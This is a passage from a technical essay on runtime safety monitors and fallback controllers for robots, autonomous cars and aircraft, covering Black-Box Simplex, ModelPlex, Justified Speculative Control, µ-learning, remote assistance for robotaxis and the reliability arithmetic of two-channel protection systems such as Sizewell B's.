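In the earlier example, the train has 131 metres left and its complex controller always proposes to accelerate. In the first cycle, the fallback controller suggests accelerating for one second and then braking to a stop. This plan would stop the train just short of the limit, so the monitor stores it and the train accelerates. In the next cycle, any plan that begins with acceleration would overshoot the limit, so the monitor rejects it. The train instead follows the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake, and it will stop in time even if the fallback controller produces only nonsense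 from then on.

The safety proof resembles the one for Simplex. Its invariant is that the stored plan is permanently safe. The machine must start with such a plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another that has passed the check.

This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan, but the complex controller would then never control the system. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the complex controller keeps full control when each of its commands leaves the system a way to reach safety, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

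In the first of two sets of simulations testing the design, robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The researchers limited the controllers' computation so that some of their plans would be dangerous. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, and every robot still reached its target. The closest any two robots came was 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

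The second set used simulated F-16s, all flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were designed for two aircraft, and the researchers adapted them to larger groups. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
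|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The monitor kept the networks' mistakes from bringing aircraft dangerously close together, both with three aircraft and with 15. The 15 aircraft ended up flying something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but took unnecessarily wide detours, and Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended paths.

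The main drawback is that the monitor has more work to do. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues acknowledge in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* that it has to check plans quickly for the machine to run smoothly. Their simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a single processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second control cycle. A quarter turn at the networks' strongest setting takes 30 seconds, so a real system would need faster software or several processors. If the monitor runs out of time, it falls back on the stored plan, which is safe but may take the aircraft away from their destinations.

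The simulations also had one monitor that checked the plans of all the aircraft together, and every aircraft followed its plan. Road traffic lacks this advantage because a self-driving car can plan only its own movements.

Black-Box Simplex can reject a dangerous fallback plan only if the model represents the danger. A check for collisions would accept a plan to stop in an intersection and stay there, because the car would hit nothing. It would also have accepted the Cruise car's pullover, because the software had not detected that a pedestrian was underneath. The design gives a machine more fallbacks, but something else has to determine which of them suits the situation.

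### Letting a language model choose

A language model has some general knowledge of what unusual scenes mean, so it could help make this choice. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with two language models. A fast model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with normal experience. If the scene is unusual enough, a slower model reasons about it and decides whether the robot should continue or carry out one of several fallbacks its designers prepared.

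The robot keeps moving while the slower model runs, and a fallback that was available at the start may no longer be possible when the model finishes. The planner therefore keeps all the fallbacks open in the meantime. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared and might have to stop in a lay-by. If the model takes two seconds to produce an answer, the car covers 20 metres before it can act on it and needs another 12.5 metres to stop. The lay-by must be at least 32.5 metres ahead when the model starts, or the car has to slow down while the model runs.

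*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does more of its reasoning in advance. During normal operation, models that process images and text identify possible places of safety and things that could go wrong. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot quickly plans a path to one of these places while avoiding areas that the system classifies as dangerous. Designers therefore do not have to list every fallback beforehand, but the robot's safety depends more on what the models recognise.

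If the model can choose only among fallbacks that have already passed a safety check, a bad choice cannot violate the requirement that was checked, but it can still cause harm that the check does not cover. After the Cruise collision, for example, the outcome depended on whether the car stayed put or pulled over. A model with access to the side camera might have recognised the pedestrian's legs if the car had waited for the model's output, but the car started moving again after a twentieth of a second.

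### Asking a remote person

People are still better than software at recognising some strange situations, and every major robotaxi company uses remote staff. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which the person steers or brakes. In one SAE example, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to drive over it, a judgement that a monitor measuring only shapes could not make.

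This help takes time. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At the longer delay, sending a picture and receiving advice takes half a second, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene. In the Cruise accident, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Remote assistance can therefore help only when the car can wait safely for an answer.

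*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. One company's worst case was 500 milliseconds. None of the seven would disclose how often its cars need help, so outsiders cannot calculate how many staff an emergency would require.

Remote staff also make mistakes. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car that can reject advice may also reject the instruction that would get it moving. Bryant Walker Smith raised this as one possible explanation for the stalled cars in San Francisco, before Waymo published its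 account.

The number of staff sets another limit. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This can be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at the same time. But if all 829 cars in the December power cut had requested help at once, each assistant would have had nearly 12 to handle, even with no requests from other cities. A company that wants prompt answers in an emergency has to staff for the largest number of simultaneous requests, which may be many times the average.

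Extra staff would not help if the connection failed. According to Axios, the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and outside experts at first suspected that this had stalled the cars. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog instead, but an earthquake could cause both a backlog and a network failure. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars go to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot reach remote staff in time.

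For this to work, the car must be able to find a suitable place to stop without advice, and it must start looking before other stopped cars box it in. Waymo's cars could have limited how long they waited for an answer to their requests at dark signals. After, say, 20 seconds without one, a car could have treated the intersection as a four-way stop if it looked clear, or pulled over if not. Some cars would have made worse decisions than a remote assistant, but fewer would have stayed in the path of an ambulance.

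## When the world departs from the monitor's model

A fallback that has passed every check can still fail if the checks used a false model. Adaptive shields like those of Feng and colleagues can correct a number in the model, such as the strength of a train's brakes. They would not help if the model left out runaway wagons and one hit the braking train from behind.

A machine in this position first has to detect that its model is wrong, and then has to act without a proof.

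### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that turns a proved model into checks that a machine can run while it operates. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. It holds x litres and has room for m. At least once every ε seconds the controller sets a flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. In the model, the water level changes at exactly this rate. The controller may choose any flow that satisfies

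−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

because the tank then cannot overflow before the controller acts again.

The *controller monitor* checks that the chosen flow lies within these limits. The *model monitor* checks the result one cycle later. After t seconds, the tank should hold x + f·t litres, and t should be at most ε. Suppose a 10-litre tank held 9.5 litres and the controller chose an inflow of 0.3 litres per second for one second. The tank should then hold 9.8 litres. If the sensor reads 9.9, the model is leaving something out, such as a leak in the inlet valve. A practical monitor needs to tolerate small differences, because no real tank follows the equation exactly.

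As with the train, checking only whether the present state is safe would be too late, because the tank would already have overflowed.

Programmers can easily make mistakes when they write such checks by hand. For example, the tank's program sets a clock to zero in every cycle, so a programmer might require the clock to read zero at the end of the cycle, even though it has been running since the reset. ModelPlex avoids this by starting from a formula in differential dynamic logic, which uses angle brackets to state that at least one run of the model leads from the previous state to the present one. The theorem prover turns this formula into an ordinary arithmetic condition in advance and proves that the formula holds whenever the condition does. During operation, the machine only has to insert its measurements into the condition.

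The model monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which assumes a limit on how far the machine can stray from the model in one cycle. If the inlet might admit up to 0.1 litres per second more than commanded, the highest flow that can be commanded for the tank with 9.5 litres falls from 0.5 to 0.4 litres per second. As long as the deviation stays within the limit, the tank will still be safe when the model monitor raises an alarm, and a fail-safe action can begin. If the deviation has no known limit, safety can't be guaranteed, and the alarm can only start the fail-safe action as early as possible.

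For the train, that may not be early enough. Suppose fallen leaves on the rails have halved its grip. The train starts with 131 metres left, accelerates for a second and then begins to brake at 21 metres per second with 110.5 metres left. That would be just enough distance to stop with full grip, but with half the grip the train needs 220.5 metres. After a second of braking, its speed is 20 metres per second instead of the predicted 19, so the model monitor raises an alarm. But the train is already braking as hard as it can, and it will overshoot by 110 metres.

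### Justified Speculative Control

Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer presented in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), combines ModelPlex with a program that learns by trial and error. The method is 13 lines long, the last two of which only close brackets:

| Lines | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Take in the learner, its possible actions, a starting state and the two monitors |
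| 2–3 | Set the previous and current states to the starting state and the last action to "do nothing", so that the first check passes |
| 4 | Repeat the remaining lines until the task ends |
| 5 | Ask the model monitor whether the last action explains the change from the previous state to the current one |
| 6 | If it does, let the learner choose among the actions that the controller monitor allows |
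| 7–8 | If it does not, let the learner choose any action at all |
| 9–11 | Carry out the action, observe the new state and let the learner learn from the result |

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate throughout, the machine never enters an unsafe state, even during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The proof doesn't require a separate fallback controller, but it does require the controller monitor to always allow the learner at least one action.

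Once the model has failed, the proof no longer applies. The learner is then "justified" in speculating, because the model that ruled out the other actions has turned out to be false.

Line 5 checks only the previous cycle, so the monitor can restrict the learner again after the safety guarantee has been lost. Suppose a jolt makes the check fail when the train has 110.5 metres left and is moving at 21 metres per second. For one cycle the learner may do anything, and it accelerates. The train responds exactly as the model predicts, so in the next cycle the check passes and line 6 allows only braking. But the train now needs 121 metres to stop and has only 89. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only trains that start inside the invariant.

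### The cruise-control simulation

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another along a straight line. The learner observed the gap between the cars and how fast it was changing, and could accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-term rewards for each action in each state.

After training, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. They counted how often the car crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the leader, or followed steadily. In a second version, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent, which the model did not allow for. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

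| World | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbances | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbances | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all the crashes, but the car usually stayed safe by falling too far behind the car it was supposed to follow. It fell behind from 96 per cent of the starting states and drove steadily from less than 4 per cent. By Fulton and Platzer's own figures, their learner fell behind more than five times as often as the ordinary one, although they write that it did so less often. The proved model permits this behaviour because a car that always increases the gap never crashes.

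They also tried giving the learner an extra reward, whenever the model had failed, for reducing the mismatch between the model and the observed motion, which encourages the learner to return to states that the model describes. With a disturbance probability of 50 per cent, the number of starts that ended in a crash fell from 41 to 34. At 25 per cent it fell from 18 to 16, and at 5 per cent from 3 to 2. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

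The problem is tiny, with one dimension, three actions and perfect knowledge of the state. Ordinary Q-learning was a weak baseline, since it still crashed from four-fifths of the starting states after 100,000 steps. The disturbance was also mild, because after each jump the cars again moved exactly as modelled.

Most importantly, the experiment did not test the rule in lines 7 and 8. Fulton and Platzer compared their learner with one that was never restricted. To find out whether lifting the restrictions helps, they would have had to compare their learner with one that kept obeying the controller monitor after the model had failed, and with one that handed over to a fallback controller.

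### More freedom or less?

The case for more freedom is strongest when the old restrictions leave no good action. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, or the mine will flood. It must be off when there is methane, because running the pump could set off an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks a rule, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

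A monitor's restrictions can also forbid the only action that would avoid a collision. A car that detects a truck with no working brakes approaching from behind might need to accelerate and get closer to the car in front than its monitor allows. If the monitor's model includes only the car in front, following its rules could cause the collision with the truck.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that lets a learning algorithm choose any action in most states but imposes a precomputed safe action near danger. The system also estimates from experience how strongly unmodelled forces act on the machine in different places. If new observations contradict those estimates, it imposes the safe action sooner.

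They tested this on a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. When they switched on a fan, it exerted a force the quadrotor had never encountered. The quadrotor with the extra check retreated from the disturbed air. Without the check, it could hit the ground, even though its safety controller already allowed for some disturbance. Retreating worked because the fan disturbed only part of the room, and the quadrotor's model was still accurate elsewhere.

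Even restrictions from a wrong model can be better than none. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test in which a machine moved among obstacles at 4 metres per second with less grip than its planner and safety filter assumed. With friction at 0.70 instead of 1.0, the machine was unsafe on 7 of 16 layouts using the planner alone and on 1 with the filter added. At 0.85 the numbers were 3 and 0. At 0.70 the filter also increased the number of layouts on which the machine reached its goal from 6 to 11. The sample is small, and a difference as large as 7 against 1 would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

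The choice depends largely on what the model got wrong. If the train's brakes are weaker than assumed, braking is still the best action, but it should have begun sooner. Less grip likewise makes avoiding obstacles more important. In such cases the model's numbers are wrong, but its restrictions still favour the safer action. In the mine, an assumption that made the rules compatible has failed, and changing the numbers will not restore it.

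How well prepared the controller is for the new situation also matters. A learner that has never been trained on slippery roads has no special ability to drive on one, and Q-learning deliberately tries actions with unknown results. Giving it complete freedom when its mistakes could kill someone is hard to justify. The case is stronger for a planner with extensive training on slippery roads. For most machines, then, the sensible default is to keep the restrictions that don't depend on the failed assumption and to retreat if there is somewhere to go. ModelPlex can help engineers find the failed assumption because it checks separate conditions on the action, the motion and the timing.

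The two sides overlap. Fulton and Platzer's extra reward encourages the learner to return to familiar states, as the quadrotor did. In their overview of safe AI, they describe unrestricted action as a best-effort measure and say that a machine should use an unverified model only as a last resort.

### Obeying several models at once

Designers can postpone that last resort by giving the machine more than one model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a version called µ-learning, in which each model has its own safety proof and monitors. In every cycle, the machine discards the models contradicted by what it just observed, then chooses only among actions that are safe under every remaining model.

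Suppose a train has three models, which differ in how strongly they assume it can brake:

| Braking in the model | Speed after braking for 1 s from 20 m/s | Distance needed to allow acceleration at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 19 m/s | 241 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 18.5 m/s | 167.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 18 m/s | 130.75 m |

At first the train must obey all three models, so at 20 metres per second it may accelerate only if at least 241 metres remain. If it brakes for a second and slows to 18 metres per second, it can discard the first two models. After that, 130.75 metres are enough at 20 metres per second.

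The machine is always safe if one of its models is accurate. An accurate model always fits what happens, so the machine never discards it. Every action the machine takes is therefore safe according to that model, and the model's proof shows that the machine stays safe.

A train that never brakes produces no data about its brakes, so Fulton and Platzer add a version that sometimes requires an action that will rule out a model, provided the action is safe according to all the models. If such an action is always available for every wrong model, the probability that any wrong model remains approaches zero. That condition does not always hold, and the machine may then keep some unnecessarily strict restrictions.

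Engineers need a supply of proved models for this to work. Fulton and Platzer developed programs that change a model and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the controller to match. Another changes a stationary obstacle in the model into one that moves in a circle, so that a robot that can't tell whether an object will stay still or circle can allow for both. A third builds the equations and the controller from recorded data.

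In another cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to its commands. The factor stayed the same during each training episode but could differ between episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, µ-learning had no crashes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, and earned more reward. This is some evidence for preparing alternative models instead of releasing the learner when the first model fails. However, µ-learning's designers had prepared for this kind of change by including a model with the right form.

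### When none of the models is right

The guarantee does not hold if the set contains no accurate model. In that case, the machine may eventually discard every model. The published program allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model. When no models remain, every action trivially meets this condition, so the learner can again do anything.

A wrong model can also remain in use because no observation has yet contradicted it. A train's brakes might behave as the third model predicts until they overheat on a long descent. Every test on level track would support that model, so the train would discard the more cautious models it would need on the descent.

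The same thing happens if the world changes. Suppose the train discards its two cautious models on dry rails and then reaches wet ones, where it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The remaining model fails, but the train has already discarded the one that describes wet rails. In one variant, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set whenever the machine begins a new part of its task, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing after an intersection. This helps only if the change happens at one of those points.

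AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, solve this problem by never discarding a model permanently. Their safety filter scores each model by its total squared prediction error E over the last few control cycles. It then obeys every model that satisfies

E ≤ E_min + η,

where E_min is the lowest score and η is a tolerance that the designers choose. With η = 0, the filter obeys only the best-fitting model. A large enough η makes it obey all of them. Once the train had spent a few cycles on wet rails, the model for wet rails would have the lowest error and return to use.

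The guarantee no longer needs an exactly accurate model, only that the filter retains a model at least as pessimistic as reality about the safety condition and that some command satisfies all the retained models. But the filter cannot calculate how large η must be to keep such a model, so AL-Sunni and colleagues chose η by experiment. The first few cycles after a change are also risky because the filter is still using errors from before the change.

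In the main simulation, a quadrotor had to fly through five narrow gates while carrying an unknown load in a wind that repeatedly reversed direction. The filter had 11,341 models, none of which matched the simulated conditions exactly. It brought the quadrotor safely to the goal from all 26 starting points. Three filters that adjusted a single estimate had success rates of 62 to 88 per cent. A filter that always assumed the worst case kept the quadrotor safe, but only because the quadrotor climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and did not return.

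Every collision under the three adjusting filters came after the filter had found no command that met its conditions and the software had passed on the main controller's command unchanged. That controller was designed to fly straight to the goal and did not avoid obstacles. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable by then, but the main controller was a poor fallback for when the model breaks down.

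AL-Sunni and colleagues also tested a 250,000-model version on a small drone. A fan pushed the drone towards an obstacle as it flew past. The drone came too close in six of eight flights with one fixed model, and in none with the adaptive filter. They later cut loose a swinging weight in mid-flight, and the drone stayed safe. These tests used η = 0, so safety depended on the best-fitting model being good enough.

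### Detecting that a learned model is wrong

Many robots now rely on a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from camera images and the robot's actions. It has no equations that ModelPlex could turn into a check. Designers often train several such networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* that this warning can fail. They trained networks to predict a simulated car's motion, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks all made the same mistake, so their predictions continued to agree until the car crashed.

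Cao and Bansal's safety filter instead compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, as ModelPlex does. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction might be, and judges an action by the worst outcome within that distance, so it becomes more cautious as the errors grow. In the slippery area, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

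Cao and Bansal also tested a method that treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe. When a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, this method had the fewest failures under altered conditions, but the arm often stalled. Their own filter allowed somewhat more failures, but the arm completed the task more often. They also tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to tip a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded movements and delaying the images the filter received. It prevented twice as many failures as the best of three earlier methods.

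The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's estimate, but does not cover safety itself. The limit is also loose. With the settings for the real arm, it allows the error to exceed the estimate in 45 per cent of the time steps, plus an amount that shrinks as the run gets longer. The limit holds with a probability of at least 75 per cent, provided the new run resembles those used to set up the filter.

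A robot also cannot check its predictions against observations in places it has not visited. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that discovers a shortcut. The robot's world model predicts that the route is safe, but has no data about the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that robots mark such routes as uncertified until they have evidence. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet built the whole system it describes.

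*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly recommends that monitors distinguish assumptions known to hold, assumptions known to be violated, and assumptions whose status is unknown, for instance because evidence is missing or outdated. Justified Speculative Control has only two outcomes, so a broken sensor would have to count either as a good fit or as permission to do anything, and neither is a sensible response to missing data.

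Engineers also need to decide what the machine will do if each assumption fails and how soon it must act, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends. For example, the train could check its brakes every few minutes while the track ahead is clear, so that it still has time to slow down if they are weak. It also makes sense to watch for signs of gradual decline, such as a safety filter intervening more often each week, because the model may be getting worse long before any single check fails.

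### Repairing the rules

Georgescu and colleagues go further and let the system rewrite its own rules. When it detects that an assumption has failed, it pauses the learner, weakens the assumption to fit what has happened, and checks whether a controller could still meet all the original requirements. If none could, it weakens the requirements as little as possible and builds a new shield.

In the mine, the system would drop the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. Since the pump cannot be both on and off, at least one requirement must then be weakened. The system might require the pump to run in high water only if there is no methane. The resulting rules are readable, so an engineer can see which protection the system has removed.

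Georgescu and colleagues report that learners with this shield obeyed the rules perfectly and earned nearly the best possible reward, both in the mine and in the video game Seaquest. Perfect obedience means less after a repair, however, because the learner is obeying weaker rules. A logical search for the smallest change also doesn't account for whether a flood or an explosion would be worse, though the mine's operators could rank the requirements in advance. The system also has to pause while it looks for new rules. The water keeps rising during the pause, and a car at speed would need a safe way to wait.

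## How confident one can be in the layered system

A safety proof does not show how often a layered system will do harm, because a monitor can misread the scene, a fallback can make matters worse and a model can be wrong. Anyone who approves the system needs an estimate of that rate. The most direct method is to run the system and count its failures, but this takes far too long for the rarest and worst failures.

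### How much testing can show

If failures happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that a machine runs for n hours without one is e^(−rn). This chance is 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the machine has to run for three billion hours without failing, which is about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years.

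Aviation uses this one-in-a-billion figure for failures that could bring down an airliner. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give one explanation in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, and each failure happens once in a billion hours, the fleet can expect about one catastrophe in its lifetime.

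The same arithmetic applies to autonomous cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

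Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aircraft makers reach their much stronger claims by combining tests with knowledge of the design. Suppose careful analysis justifies 95 per cent confidence that a system has no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it will fail in the next 10n hours is below 4 per cent, even if the possible fault has the worst-case failure rate.

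Most of this confidence comes from the analysis, because 95 per cent confidence in a faultless design already limits the chance of any failure to 5 per cent. The result depends on whether the engineers' 95 per cent confidence was justified. They could not justify such confidence in a neural network, because nobody understands its workings in enough detail.

An aircraft type also does not need evidence for its whole service life when it enters service. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and each year without a failure then adds evidence that the next will be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this exposes early passengers to more risk than later ones, but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start.

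### Why the failure rates do not simply multiply

If a complex controller mishandles one danger in a thousand and the monitor misses one in a thousand, both will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli identified independence as the key assumption behind using several versions of a program, and argued that engineers cannot establish it by testing. Littlewood and Rushby add that in careful experiments, separately developed programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

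Multiplying the layers' failure rates can understate the risk that they all fail, because some situations are hard for every layer. Suppose 1 per cent of dangers are hard, and each of two layers fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each layer then fails on one danger in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million for both failing. But both layers fail on 1 per cent of the hard dangers (0.1 × 0.1), which is one danger in 10,000, or a hundred times as many.

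In general, the chance that both layers fail is

pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pA and pB are the layers' average failure probabilities, θA and θB are their failure probabilities in a particular situation, and the covariance measures how much θA and θB vary together. In the example the covariance is 0.000099, so nearly all the joint failures come from this term. Engineers rarely know its value, and measuring it directly would require waiting for the joint failures that the two layers are meant to prevent.

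### A simple channel that may have no faults

The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software and checks its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the primary system was allowed to fail in at most one of every thousand emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby developed their result after one of them struggled to assess this pair of systems in the early 1990s.

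They describe the complex channel by how often it fails, but the simple one by the probability that it has any dangerous fault at all. They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. They assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex one does. The system then fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

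P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

The probability that the complex channel fails can be multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect because the simple channel's perfection does not vary between emergencies. A hard emergency makes failures more likely, but it cannot put a fault into a channel that has none. Once both probabilities are known, a failure of the complex channel does not change the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

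If both probabilities are 10⁻³, the system's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶. This figure is an average over two possibilities, because the engineers do not know whether the simple channel is perfect. Suppose a fleet of machines with the same software meets a million dangers. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the simple channel is perfect and none of the dangers causes a crash, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is imperfect and up to 1,000 of them do. The average is at most one crash, but a regulator may reasonably prefer the near-certainty of one crash to a small chance of 1,000.

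The two probabilities also need different evidence. Engineers can estimate pA down to about 10⁻⁴ with random tests that match real operation. They must judge pB from proofs and the absence of failures in tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience assessing such a probability. A proof does not make pB zero, because the specification may be wrong. If a test reveals a single dangerous fault, the channel is not perfect and the engineers have to replace it.

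Both channels may also depend on the same sensor or the same mistaken requirement. If C is the probability of such a shared fault, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

With C at 10⁻⁵ and the other two at 10⁻³, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is eleven times the simple product. Making either channel ten times more reliable would then barely lower this figure. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because some doubt about shared faults always remains.

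A later method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo handles uncertainty about pA and pB by multiplying the upper bounds claimed for them and adding the doubts about each claim. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

For a self-driving car, the shared part is mainly perception. Littlewood and Rushby stress that a perfect monitor is only one that correctly checks the condition its designers chose. That condition, as measured by sensors, matches real danger better in some situations than in others, so engineers must treat the mismatch as a failure rate. Suppose the complex controller creates a danger once in 1,000 hours and the monitor's logic has a 10⁻³ probability of being imperfect. Faulty logic then lets through at most one danger in a million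 hours. If the sensors also miss one danger in a hundred, another gets through every 100,000 hours, and proving the monitor's software correct would not prevent this.

### The cost of acting needlessly

A second layer can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate a total risk per hour for a complex channel with a monitor:

c₁ × (M₁ + F × p₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × p₂).

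The first half covers missed failures, where c₁ is the loss from each one, F is the complex channel's failure rate, and p₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures. The second half covers needless interventions, where c₂ is the loss from each one, G is the rate at which a faulty monitor raises false alarms, and p₂ is the probability that the monitor has this kind of fault. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed failures and needless interventions, respectively, that come from parts the channel and the monitor share.

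Suppose there are no shared faults, F is one in 1,000 hours, G is one in 10 hours, and p₁ and p₂ are both 10⁻³. On average, the system then misses a failure once in a million hours and intervenes needlessly once in 10,000 hours. If a needless intervention does a hundredth of the harm of a missed failure, the two contribute equally to the risk, and the total is one five-hundredth of the risk without a monitor. If needless interventions are as harmful as missed failures, they account for 99 per cent of the remaining risk.

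A 1997 accident showed how dangerous a flawed monitor specification can be. The pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when an onboard monitor triggered a reset that blanked their main instrument displays. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible and took such readings as a sign that a data connection had failed, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor's software worked exactly as specified, so even a monitor with a p₂ of zero would have done the same.

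Precautions against false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had kept a computer's correct commands from reaching the fuel pumps. A separate device could detect the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both main fuel computers had failed, a rule probably meant to prevent false alarms. The crew noticed the problem themselves and landed in Amsterdam.

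Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor should instead have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. An uneven distribution would have been noticeable much earlier in the flight, and a false alarm would only have sent the pilots to a checklist. They think no monitor would have been good enough for Flight 903, and that the designers needed a more reliable data connection.

### Sha's model of complexity and effort

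Reliability also depends on how much work engineers can put into each part. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, starts from three assumptions. More complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability of running for a time t without a failure, C is complexity, E is the effort spent and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity has the same effect as halving the effort.

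Suppose that a complex component fails once in ten years on average when it gets the whole budget. The designers could instead divide the budget among three versions that vote, or give a tenth of it to a backup that is a tenth as complex. The formula gives these chances of getting through a year:

| Design | Original budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One complex component | 90.5% | 99.0% |
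| Three complex versions, majority vote | 83.3% | 99.7% |
| Complex component and simple backup | 99.0% | 99.99% |

On the original budget, three versions do worse than one because each gets only a third of the effort. The lecture's general lesson is that more components can mean "spreading thinner". But three versions beat one with ten times the budget, so this lesson depends on the size of the budget. The simple backup does best on both budgets.

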